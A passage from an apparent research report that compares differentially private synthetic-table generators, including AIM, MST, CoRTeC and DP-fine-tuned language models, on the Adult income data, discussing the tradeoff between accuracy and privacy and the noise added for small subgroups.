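| AIM | 0.883 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 0.836 | 0.172 |
| MST | 0.804 | 0.083 |
| DP-2Stage (GPT-2 with DP-SGD) | 0.484 | 0.454 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, given only the column names | 0.844 | 0.305 |

AIM and CoRTeC did as well as real records here, but the comparison favors them because their counts used all 26,048 training records, and a classifier trained on 4,000 real records reached 0.914. CoRTeC is no more accurate than AIM, so its main advantage is that the data owner can inspect and reuse the counts.

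Protection has to be judged together with usefulness. Ward and colleagues found that DP-2Stage blocked their string attack completely at $\varepsilon=10$, but classifiers trained on the rows it generated did no better than guessing.

A synthetic table can get a good prediction score without resembling the real table. Gemini's table had a large error on pairs of columns, yet it trained a better classifier than MST's did. Gemini could generate such a table without any information from the private records because it had already learned roughly how income relates to education and work from its training data, which may have included Adult itself.

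Accuracy falls more with smaller tables. In Li and colleagues' tests on five tables, one covering only 1,000 people, AIM's average prediction score was 0.213 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.462 at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 0.561 for ordinary generators. Unlike Nnona, they found that MST did better than AIM. Li and colleagues used different software and more tables than Nnona, so it is uncertain which method is better.

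Small tables lose more accuracy because the noise added to a count does not shrink when the count covers fewer people. For a subgroup of 150 people, the income rate that CoRTeC publishes has a typical error of about 0.1 at $\varepsilon=2$, 0.2 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.4 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. CoRTeC therefore publishes no separate rate for a subgroup whose noisy count is below 150. Small tables also need this protection most, because ordinary generators memorize them most.
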